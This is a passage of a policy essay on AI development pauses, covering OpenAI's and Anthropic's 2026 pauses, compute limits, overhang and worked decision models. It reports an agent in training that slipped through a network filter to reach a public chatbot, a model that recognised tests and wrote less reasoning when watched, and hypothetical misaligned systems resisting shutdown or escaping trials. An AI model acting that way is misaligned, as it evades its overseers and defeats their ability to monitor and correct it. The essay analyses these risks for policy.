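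A second pause followed an incident on September 20. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes how an agent in training, meant to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said work would resume once it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. The pause ended on October 1, after 11 days, but OpenAI had said it would not continue training the model involved.

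When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. According to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026), Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that it could continue past January if the company's safeguards were not ready. The delay was still in effect in early December.

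Anthropic's delay is conditional, like the pause that Barnett fears would never end. But Anthropic decides whether the condition has been met, and it loses money while it waits. An outside regulator would not lose that money and would take the blame if something went wrong, so it might well demand more proof that the condition had been met.

A company's voluntary commitments are more likely to weaken than to become permanent. Mowshowitz thinks the promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees has already weakened, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei has also promised to stop if he comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how he would find this out in time. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposed law would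 stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Neither critic worries that these pauses will last too long.

### Whether commercial pressure would end a pause

AI has far more money behind it and many more users than supersonic flight or modified maize ever had. More than a billion people use it. A pause would disappoint customers in every industry, as well as investors and armed forces, and companies would lobby hard to end it. These pressures are a good reason to expect AI restrictions to be less durable than most of those in the table.

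Commercial pressure, however, works against a pause before it begins as well as after. A long mandatory pause would therefore probably pass only after a serious AI disaster had alarmed the public so much that the industry could not block the pause, as German nuclear companies could not block the phase-out after Fukushima. The companies would already have lost the argument once, and the memory of the disaster might keep them from winning it for years.

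A restriction can also last because the companies it affects stop opposing it. By the time the last German reactors closed, their owners had lost interest in nuclear power, and they rejected calls to restart them. Skilled staff were retiring, and the companies had invested in other things. After a ten-year pause on new models, AI companies might likewise have found other ways to make money. Some might prefer the pause because it would spare them expensive training runs.

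Commercial pressure is likely to keep most AI pauses short, especially those imposed by a single country with competitors abroad. It is less likely to shorten a worldwide ban adopted after a catastrophe.

### What sunset clauses achieve

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Without one, a restriction stays in place if the legislature does nothing, which is common. The American ban on certain semi-automatic rifles, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

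Legislatures can repeatedly renew temporary laws or make them permanent. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A three-year moratorium on taxing internet access began in 1998, and Congress extended it several times before making it permanent in 2016. A sunset clause forces legislators to reconsider a restriction, but a majority can still vote to keep it permanently.

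A law can also keep a restriction in place until a condition is met. In 1976 California prohibited new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Fifty years later, the United States still has no permanent site for that waste. The condition depended on the federal government, which California did not control. The Sanders and Casar pause has a similar weakness, because it would end only once a new federal department was fully staffed and had its rules in place. A later Congress that refused to fund the department could prolong the pause without voting for it.

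Whether an expiry date is worth having depends on how bad a premature end would be. In the earlier worked example, deploying a new AI system at once brought 10, and the system then had a 0.8 chance of being good and bringing another 100, and a 0.2 chance of being bad and costing 300. Waiting gave up the 10. Let a be the chance that the government lifts its restriction if the system is good, and b the chance that the restriction ends even though the system is bad. Then

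value of waiting = 80a − 60b

If an open-ended restriction ends in 60 per cent of the cases where the system is good and never where it is bad, waiting is worth 48, still more than the 30 from deploying at once (10 + 80 − 60). A sunset clause might end the restriction in 95 per cent of the good cases but also in 30 per cent of the bad ones, because a busy or divided legislature sometimes lets a useful restriction lapse. Waiting would then be worth 58, so the clause would help.

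If the bad system would cause a loss of 3,000 instead of 300, the open-ended restriction is still worth 48, but the one with a sunset clause is worth −104. At these probabilities, the clause does more harm than good once the possible loss exceeds about 470. Expiry dates therefore suit reporting rules and short pauses better than a ban intended to prevent extinction. A law imposing such a ban could require a recorded vote every few years on whether to continue it, and keep the ban in force until the vote took place.

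Some treaties with expiry dates have become permanent, and others have lapsed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no treaty to replace it.

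## Pauses that could make a later catastrophe more likely

Some critics argue that a badly designed pause would raise the chance of the AI catastrophe that its supporters want to prevent. The harm would then be human extinction or a permanent loss of control, so M would equal L, and the dispute is only about probability, not how permanent the harm would be.

This kind of backfire is easiest to count in the test Δp × L > D + q × M as a reduction in Δp, the amount by which the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe. Suppose safety work during a pause would lower that chance by three percentage points, and a jump in capabilities afterwards would raise it by one. Δp is then two points, and the pause may well pass the test. If the jump would raise the chance by four points instead, Δp is minus one, and the pause would do harm even if D and q × M were both zero.

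### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten), a survey of a 2023 debate, illustrates this with the six-month pause that thousands of people had requested in an open letter. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and companies would then rush to use all the improvements at once. Sudden progress would replace the gradual progress that lets people find faults in fairly simple systems. Everyone in the debate thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month pause.

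The size of the jump depends on how fast chips and methods improve. Belrose assumed in 2023 that the performance a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years. Methods improve much faster. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need about a sixth as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues used one-third instead of one-sixth. The table applies Belrose's and Epoch's rates to a two-year pause.

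| What the pause restricts | Unused gain when it ends |
|---|---|
| Only the computing power in each training run | 1.7 times |
| All training of better models, while research and chipmaking continue | 63 times |
| The same, with research at half its usual speed | 10 times |
| Training, research and chip improvement | Almost none |

The gain in the top row is small because companies would use each new method as they found it, so their models would keep improving during the pause. The figures exclude any extra chips companies might buy in the meantime. A six-month ban on training would store up a gain of only about 2.8 times, while outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used more than 50 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as it had for GPT-3. The overhang from a short pause therefore looks manageable.

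Even a large overhang would not normally take AI beyond the level it would have reached without the pause. Suppose companies usually produce a new generation of models every six months. They stop for two years, then catch up in the next six months. After two and a half years they have the fifth generation, as they would have anyway, but five generations' worth of progress has arrived in six months. The pause has helped if safety depends mainly on how many years researchers and governments have to prepare, but it has done harm if safety depends on experience with each generation before the next arrives. Belrose holds the second view and thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from sudden jumps.

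Governments could avoid the jump by raising the limits in stages. At the rates above, chips and methods together normally multiply what companies can use by about 1.7 every three months. If a government let it triple every three months instead, roughly twice the usual pace, companies would clear the two-year backlog in about 21 months. Belrose doubts that governments would raise the limits in such an orderly way. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant in the debate, worried that the United States might end a pause early because China was catching up, which would release the overhang at a bad moment.

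### Limits on computing power alone

Governments can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model can do, so many proposals limit computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives reasons to doubt that such limits would be enough. Algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without slowing its research, even if it used no more than 10²⁶ operations in any training run.

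Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, the threshold in the California and New York laws. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs.

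A cap of 10²⁶ operations per run would slow companies down without stopping them. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, after two years a run at the cap would match one that used 36 times as much computation with the older methods. The overhang would be small, but only because so much progress had continued under the cap.

A limit on a company's total computing power would do more. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments as well as the final training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many new methods help much more in large runs than in small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A cap could make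 such methods harder to discover. It could also add to the overhang, since raising the cap would immediately make known methods more useful.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Kaplan objects that companies could evade a limit on loss by doing more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137, so a limit on loss could have blocked it while allowing the more capable o3.

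Kaplan also suspects that more reinforcement learning would make models less safe, because one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the model with the weakest pretraining to 2.67 for the one with the strongest. This is weak evidence, because the model with the best score was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

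Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that companies held at a pretraining limit could also spend the time looking for better training methods. Nobody could predict how much they would find. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much, so even an accurate forecast of loss would not reliably predict the jump in capabilities after the limit was lifted.

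Kaplan would instead track capability after all training, whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. A limit based on these measures would be harder to get round than a cap on computing power, but it would require much more access and judgement. It would also prevent companies from using better methods to exceed the limit, so more of those methods would accumulate for later use.

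### Safety research on older models

Belrose's other main argument is that a pause would weaken the research meant to justify it. That research depends on trial and error, and during a pause researchers could test their ideas only on models that already existed, which in 2023 meant GPT-4 or weaker. Belrose considers the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 a kind of natural pause. With no general-purpose system to study, researchers relied on theory and small experiments, and Belrose thinks much of what they produced was useless or misleading.

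Others in the 2023 debate thought the early theorists had done better than that. The few safety researchers Alexander had asked also told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. Researchers would have far more to work on now. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that they could keep studying existing models during a slowdown. She describes tests of OpenAI's Astra in which the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. When told that someone was reading its written reasoning, the model wrote down much less. The testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

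That is a good reason to spend longer on Astra before building its successor. But it also partly supports Belrose, because researchers who had only GPT-4 could not have learned how to test a model that often recognises tests, and the next generation may have faults that Astra lacks. So a pause of a year or two would probably help safety research, but one of several decades might leave researchers with little more to learn from the models they had.

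Companies also have newer models than the public does. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186 on its capability index, according to 机器之心, while its best released model scored 179. A pause that gave outside researchers access to these newer models could improve their research, at least for a while.

Companies can move staff to safety work during a pause, whereas Belrose assumes that safety work would stagnate while other work stopped. When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, it moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and related work, with more than 100 other staff to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but exempts safety research from the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that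 the company decides what counts as safety research. Because better control of a model often makes it more useful too, a law with this exemption would need someone outside the company to decide doubtful cases.

### The cost of pausing too early

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom warns that people who had lived through an early pause that seemed pointless would be less willing to accept a later one that would do more good. Even a failed campaign for a pause might discredit those who gave the warning, if no disaster followed.

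Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, raised a similar concern in 2023. If everyone had shared his views, he would have liked the whole world to pause at once, but he expected that campaigners might get only a partial pause. If a law banned large training runs but not improvements to chips and methods, people might later decide that its supporters had "cried wolf" and lift it. Progress could then be extraordinarily fast, so the public's loss of patience would make the overhang worse. Karnofsky still thought, with little confidence, that an American moratorium with broad public support would probably be good, but he thought a weakly enforced executive order that the next president might cancel would be bad.

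Suppose an early pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a later one would cut it by five, but the early pause would make people less willing to pause again. Leaving other drawbacks aside, the early pause is worth having unless it lowers the chance of the later one by more than 20 percentage points.

There is no good measurement of that effect, but there has been little sign of it since 2023. Companies ignored the open letter's request and no catastrophe followed, which is when Bostrom expects people to stop listening. Yet more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies have since signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026), an interview with the safety writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*,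 participants discuss how the Hugging Face attack got through to people when years of talk about extinction had not.

None of this shows what would happen after a long pause that cost people money. OpenAI's pause in August did not stop it from pausing again in September, but both pauses were short. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning its delay became news, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

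The incidents of 2026 have weakened the claim that a pause would come too early. In 2023, campaigners based their case for a pause on what future models might do, but now they can point to agents that broke into another company's systems. AI also contributes more to its own development. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers believed much of the increase came from AI's own help. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

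The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. If so, its acceleration is weaker evidence of how soon AI will take over AI research, and the most useful time for a pause may be further off. If Cotra is right, waiting for the ideal moment to pause could mean missing it.

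Alexander's survey uses the term "surgical pause" for a pause just before AI becomes dangerous, and Bostrom's timing results also favour a short delay late in development. But it is hard to know when that moment has come. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* describes an arrangement that depends less on guessing the date. The United States and China would prepare the monitoring first and agree on a "red line" that would trigger a pause and "green lines", the safeguards required before resuming. People would be less likely to call such a pause pointless, since it would begin only after an event both governments had already agreed was serious. In Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander still favours a global pause but opposes campaigns for companies and countries to stop alone, partly because these could leave everyone worse prepared if no global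 pause happens.

### Work moved into military or secret projects

Bostrom notes that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI development out of companies and into the armed forces. There would then be more work on weapons and less public scrutiny, and it could become easier for a small group to use AI to seize power. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to appear in countries that paused, and the least cautious researchers to join laboratories based in countries that had not. (Some work would also move to China, though ChinaTalk expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese laboratories too.)

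A reader of Astral Codex Ten connected this with Belrose's argument about older models. If governments built new systems in secret while safety researchers studied the last public ones, the gap between capability and safety would grow throughout the pause. Another reader replied that secrecy would at least slow development, since a secret project cannot sell its models or use public feedback to improve them. Both could be right, in which case the pause would give safety researchers more time, but they could not use it well.

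Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs makes secret projects look easier. The forum user backslashN called it bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring computing power (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest had probably needed more than 10²⁶ operations.

A rough calculation shows how long monitoring might work. Scher and colleagues were unsure whether intelligence services could find a site with 1,000 H100 chips. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, such a site would need about eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If training methods became six times more efficient each year, an equally capable model would need 10²⁴ operations after about two and a half years, and the hidden site could train it in a month. At the slower rate of improvement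 that Scher and colleagues used, reaching that point would take a little over four years.

Monitoring of chips could make a pause of a year or two fairly hard to evade, but a longer pause would also need some control over research, or much better ways to find small computing sites. To keep work from moving into the armed forces, the same limits would have to apply to military projects, and safety researchers with security clearance would have to work inside them. Two governments might accept this in their own programmes more readily than they would admit each other's inspectors.

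## Deciding when acting and waiting both close off options

When only one choice is irreversible, quasi-option value is a clear reason to favour the other. Critics argue that caution can be irreversible too, since a country might never lift a restriction or regain a lost lead. If both choices can close off options, the two risks are reasons for opposite choices, as Kolstad found for climate policy, and the better choice depends on their relative size.

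The earlier worked example can include the critics' fears with a few changes. In that example, deploying a new AI system immediately was worth 30 (an early benefit of 10, a 0.8 chance of gaining another 100, and a 0.2 chance of losing 300). Waiting to find out whether the system was good was worth 80, provided the government then allowed every good system.

### A restriction that sticks and a rival that gains

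Let s now be the probability that the government never lifts its restriction, even for a good system. Waiting is then worth

(1 − s) × 80

This is more than 30 as long as s is below 62.5 per cent, so waiting could still be the better choice even if the restriction were more likely than not to last forever.

Now suppose that s is 20 per cent, so waiting is worth 64, and that a rival may gain an advantage in the meantime. Waiting is better only if the expected loss from that advantage is below 34. A 34 per cent chance of losing 100 would reach that limit, as would a chance of about 1 per cent of losing 3,000. So someone who thinks a rival's victory would be catastrophic can oppose waiting even if it makes that victory only slightly more likely.

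The same reasoning applies to the danger from AI itself. If a bad system would cause a loss of 3,000 instead of 300, deploying at once is worth 10 + 80 − 600 = −510. Waiting is then better even if the restriction is certain to be permanent, because having no system is worth zero. With s at 20 per cent, deploying at once would be better only if the expected loss to a rival exceeded 574. That is equivalent to about a 19 per cent chance of losing 3,000, almost the same as the 20 per cent chance that the AI system is bad. When the two disasters are equally severe, the decision depends mainly on which is more likely.

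In the cases so far, a permanent restriction has meant losing only the modest benefits of a good system. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that permanent stagnation could be an existential catastrophe would value the good outcome much more highly. In the last row of the table, the assumed values are a gain of 3,000 from a good system and a loss of 3,000 from a bad one.

| What changes | Deploy now | Wait | Waiting is better if |
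|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 80 | always |
| The restriction may stick | 30 | 80 × (1 − s) | s is below 62.5% |
| s is 20%, and a rival may gain | 30 | 64 − loss to rival | the expected loss is below 34 |
| The same, and a bad system costs 3,000 | −510 | 64 − loss to rival | the expected loss is below 574 |
| A good system brings 3,000, a bad one costs 3,000, no rival | 1,810 | 2,400 × (1 − s) | s is below about 25% |

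These figures are only illustrations. Nobody has a good estimate of s for AI, because nobody has systematically counted how often governments lift temporary restrictions.

Deployment may be reversible too. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that others have downloaded. Let u be the probability that someone withdraws a bad system before it does any damage. Deploying at once is then worth 30 + 60u if the possible loss is 300, and −510 + 600u if it is 3,000. The table ignores rivals and shows how large s can be before waiting becomes the worse choice.

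| Chance of withdrawing a bad system in time (u) | Waiting is better if a bad system costs 300 and | Waiting is better if a bad system costs 3,000 and |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s is below 62.5% | s has any value |
| 50% | s is below 25% | s has any value |
| 75% | s is below about 6% | s has any value |
| 90% | never | s is below 62.5% |

The critics therefore have a good case when people can reliably switch a system off and its worst effects are moderate. If a misaligned system resisted being switched off, u would be close to zero. If that system could also cause a very large loss, even a high risk of a permanent restriction would be worth taking.

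### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study this choice in a more general model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. In their model, each industry chooses between the old technology and the new one. A disaster damages every industry using the new technology, and some of them cannot switch back.

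Society learns about the risk simply because time passes, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. An industry should adopt the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it when disaster strikes. Industries where misuse would do the least harm should adopt it first.

In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. The disaster would cost an industry one to five times its output, and half of the industries using the technology could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a future one has fallen to about 8 per cent. If the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, their formula implies that only about 3 per cent of industries should be using it by then. The share should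 rise to about 29 per cent after 30 years and 100 per cent after about 40 years.

If the technology raises growth to 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower in this model because a more powerful technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of them. This is a problem for critics who oppose delay on the grounds that AI's benefits will be so large. The result holds only when the possible damage exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

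Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports selective caution more than a general pause. They show that a government can improve on a free market by letting low-risk industries decide for themselves when to adopt the technology and making high-risk ones wait until a set date. That policy would help with harms that depend on how people use AI. It would do less about an AI system that could escape its developers' control before any industry had adopted it.

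The model also assumes that society learns just as much about the technology no matter how few industries use it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might teach people how to use it safely, which would be a reason to experiment in a few industries. Their slow timetable is therefore a poor guide for a technology people can understand only by using it.

### Learning by scaling up

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning, and their adjustable speed limit uses what the firm knows. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology at each date if it ran the firm and had only public evidence. It sets that path as the upper limit, and the firm may go more slowly.

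The firm may know more than the regulator, but it also gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure, so it will often go as far as the limit allows. If it stops short of the limit, society has at least as much reason to want caution. The regulator can therefore expect to do at least as well by setting a limit as by making every decision itself.

The worked example shows why small steps can be attractive. Suppose that waiting teaches nothing, but a trial covering a fraction f of users reveals whether the system is good. The trial brings that fraction of the early benefit and, if the system is bad, causes that fraction of the harm. This policy is worth

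80 − 50f

A trial with a tenth of users is worth 75, compared with 30 for giving everyone the system at once and 20 for waiting and learning nothing. If a bad system would cause a loss of 3,000, the trial is worth 21 and giving everyone the system at once is worth −510.

This assumes that a small trial can do only a little harm. If a misaligned system could escape from the trial and cause the full 3,000 in damage, the trial would be worth −519. Limiting the number of customers would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, so a speed limit meant to prevent such incidents would have to cover development and internal use as well as sales.

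Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the adjustable limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would keep to without a binding commitment. Other policies with the same guarantee impose the same limit but add taxes or subsidies below it, and at some point the regulator would do better to change them. This answers the fear that a regulator will abandon its plan, but only if the regulator, like the one in the model, wants what society wants and discounts the future at a steady rate.

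The proof shows what a good regulator would do, but it gives no reason to expect a good regulator. Critics have in mind regulators like the government Bostrom describes, which keeps thinking "not today" and does not discount the future at a steady rate. They also point to officials who are blamed for accidents but get no credit for benefits, and whose goals therefore differ from society's.

In the model, technology is also irreversible and the limit is fully adjustable, which amounts to setting both u and s to zero in the worked example. Critics expect governments to find a limit much harder to lift. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect effective AI regulation to be unusually difficult, even compared with regulating earlier new technologies. A limit that officials keep adjusting to new evidence would be especially demanding. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should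 be, who should set it, and how to enforce it. They also think the pause proposed in 2023 looks premature in hindsight, because researchers have learned so much from scaling up since then.

### When safety research may not work

A pause is more useful if safety research makes good progress during it, but nobody knows how quickly such research reduces the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could, despite this uncertainty, guarantee both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no AI milestone will arrive more than a year late. A year is roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

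Gan's scenario starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and many experts would put the risk far lower. The ceiling is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies.

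Without any safety research, the final model would exceed this ceiling by a factor of about 57, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if companies used all their computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, 30 months is not enough, and no policy can keep both promises.

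If safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, a fairly simple policy reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent or less. Companies do only safety research for a year, then follow their normal development path a year late. By then their computing power has quadrupled, so the same development work takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. However, customers would get no service for two and a half years, which seems politically impossible. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes, a milder version works. Customers get some service after the first seven and a half months and lose about 4 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, instead of 13 per cent.

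If safety research is less productive than assumed, the regulator has to break one of its promises. Keeping to the ceiling would delay AI by 25 months if the research were half as productive, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A conditional restriction could therefore last for years even if everyone acted in good faith.

In the worst case, where safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger because people spend longer using risky models. Gan finds that one set of rules reserving computing power for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A complete 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the early models are fairly safe and companies would later use the computing power they had built up to pass through the dangerous stages more quickly.

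That benefit comes from the overhang that Belrose feared. Gan assumes that the danger of an advance depends on its size, not on how suddenly it comes. If sudden advances are more dangerous, even the early pause might do harm.

The scenario also gives only limited support for saving a pause until late in development. If safety research is useful, it is best to pause at the start unless later models offer much better research opportunities and early findings go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to about month nine. Even then, waiting until month nine lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about three percentage points more than pausing at the start.

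### If a rival keeps going

Under the standard theory of investment, extreme uncertainty is a reason to delay, but the United States and China are both speeding up their investment in AI. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains this as a race in which each country tries to act before the other. The option to wait is worth less if a rival can act in the meantime.

A rival might deploy the same bad system and harm everyone. Let r be the probability of this if the system is bad. With s at 20 per cent, waiting is worth 64 − 60r, so it is better than deploying at once if r is below about 57 per cent. If the harm from the bad system is 3,000, waiting is better unless r is above about 96 per cent. A government that expects a rival to cause the catastrophe anyway gains little by holding back alone, but going first is better only if the government is almost certain that the rival will do so. These calculations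 leave out any power the rival would gain.

A rival's choice also depends on what it expects others to do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any time, and suggests that the results might apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety improves at a steady rate, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

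When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and both firms can pace themselves, staying within the safe limit without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself. In one example, two evenly matched firms would each earn 0.40 by pacing together and 0.345 by racing, relative to current profits. But a firm slightly ahead would earn only 0.340 if it slowed down while its rival kept racing, so neither wants to slow down alone.

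Pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide their best models, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rivals respond. This supports Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside companies, though placing them in Chinese laboratories would be much harder.

Each of these firms can resume development if the other cheats, and this threat helps deter both from cheating. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), instead assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. Both firms still stop eventually if each can see immediately when the other stops, but they may race until disaster if that information arrives slowly. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too. Besides the usual worry about lost benefits, there is therefore a strategic reason to make a pause reversible,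 since a country that could not lift its own ban could not credibly threaten to resume.

In Gan's separate model of two rival countries, a short pause by the leader alone could still help. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27 per cent if both do. The leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for more than a year, although the actual American lead is probably longer than the six months in the model.

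These figures assume that the danger ends once either country completes its development safely. If the other country's project also stays dangerous until it is complete, even a two-year joint pause leaves a 79 per cent risk, instead of 7 per cent. Some national rules can also raise the global risk if the rival keeps racing. A monthly risk ceiling, for example, makes the leader's own AI safer but slows the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up with very capable models of its own.

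### If the regulator is captured or learns little

A captured regulator might approve a dangerous system as a favour to its maker. In the worked example, this does the same harm as a test that fails to detect the danger. Let e be the share of bad systems that the regulator both detects and blocks. Waiting is then worth

(1 − s) × (20 + 60e)

When s is zero, this reduces to the earlier result for an imperfect test, and blocking just over a sixth of bad systems is enough to justify waiting. The regulator has to block more than 29 per cent if s is 20 per cent, and more than two-thirds if s is 50 per cent. A poor regulator and a restriction that tends to stick can therefore together make waiting a mistake, even if neither would alone.

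Capture may also leave fewer companies in the market. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that consolidation makes society better off in some circumstances, because dividing the same resources among more firms leads them to put more into speed and less into safety. A rule that shut out small competitors might therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe while raising prices. But the surviving companies would have more influence over the regulator. If they used it to raise a speed limit, Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee would no longer apply, since it depends on the regulator acting in society's interest.

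When a bad system would cost 3,000, the share that the regulator blocks matters even more. Unless it can block about 87 per cent of bad systems, approving the systems that pass its tests is worth less than zero, and the government should keep the restriction. A restriction that is hard to lift would then do no harm until better tests were available. Someone who values a good system at 3,000 would disagree, because for them deploying is worth 1,810 even without a test.
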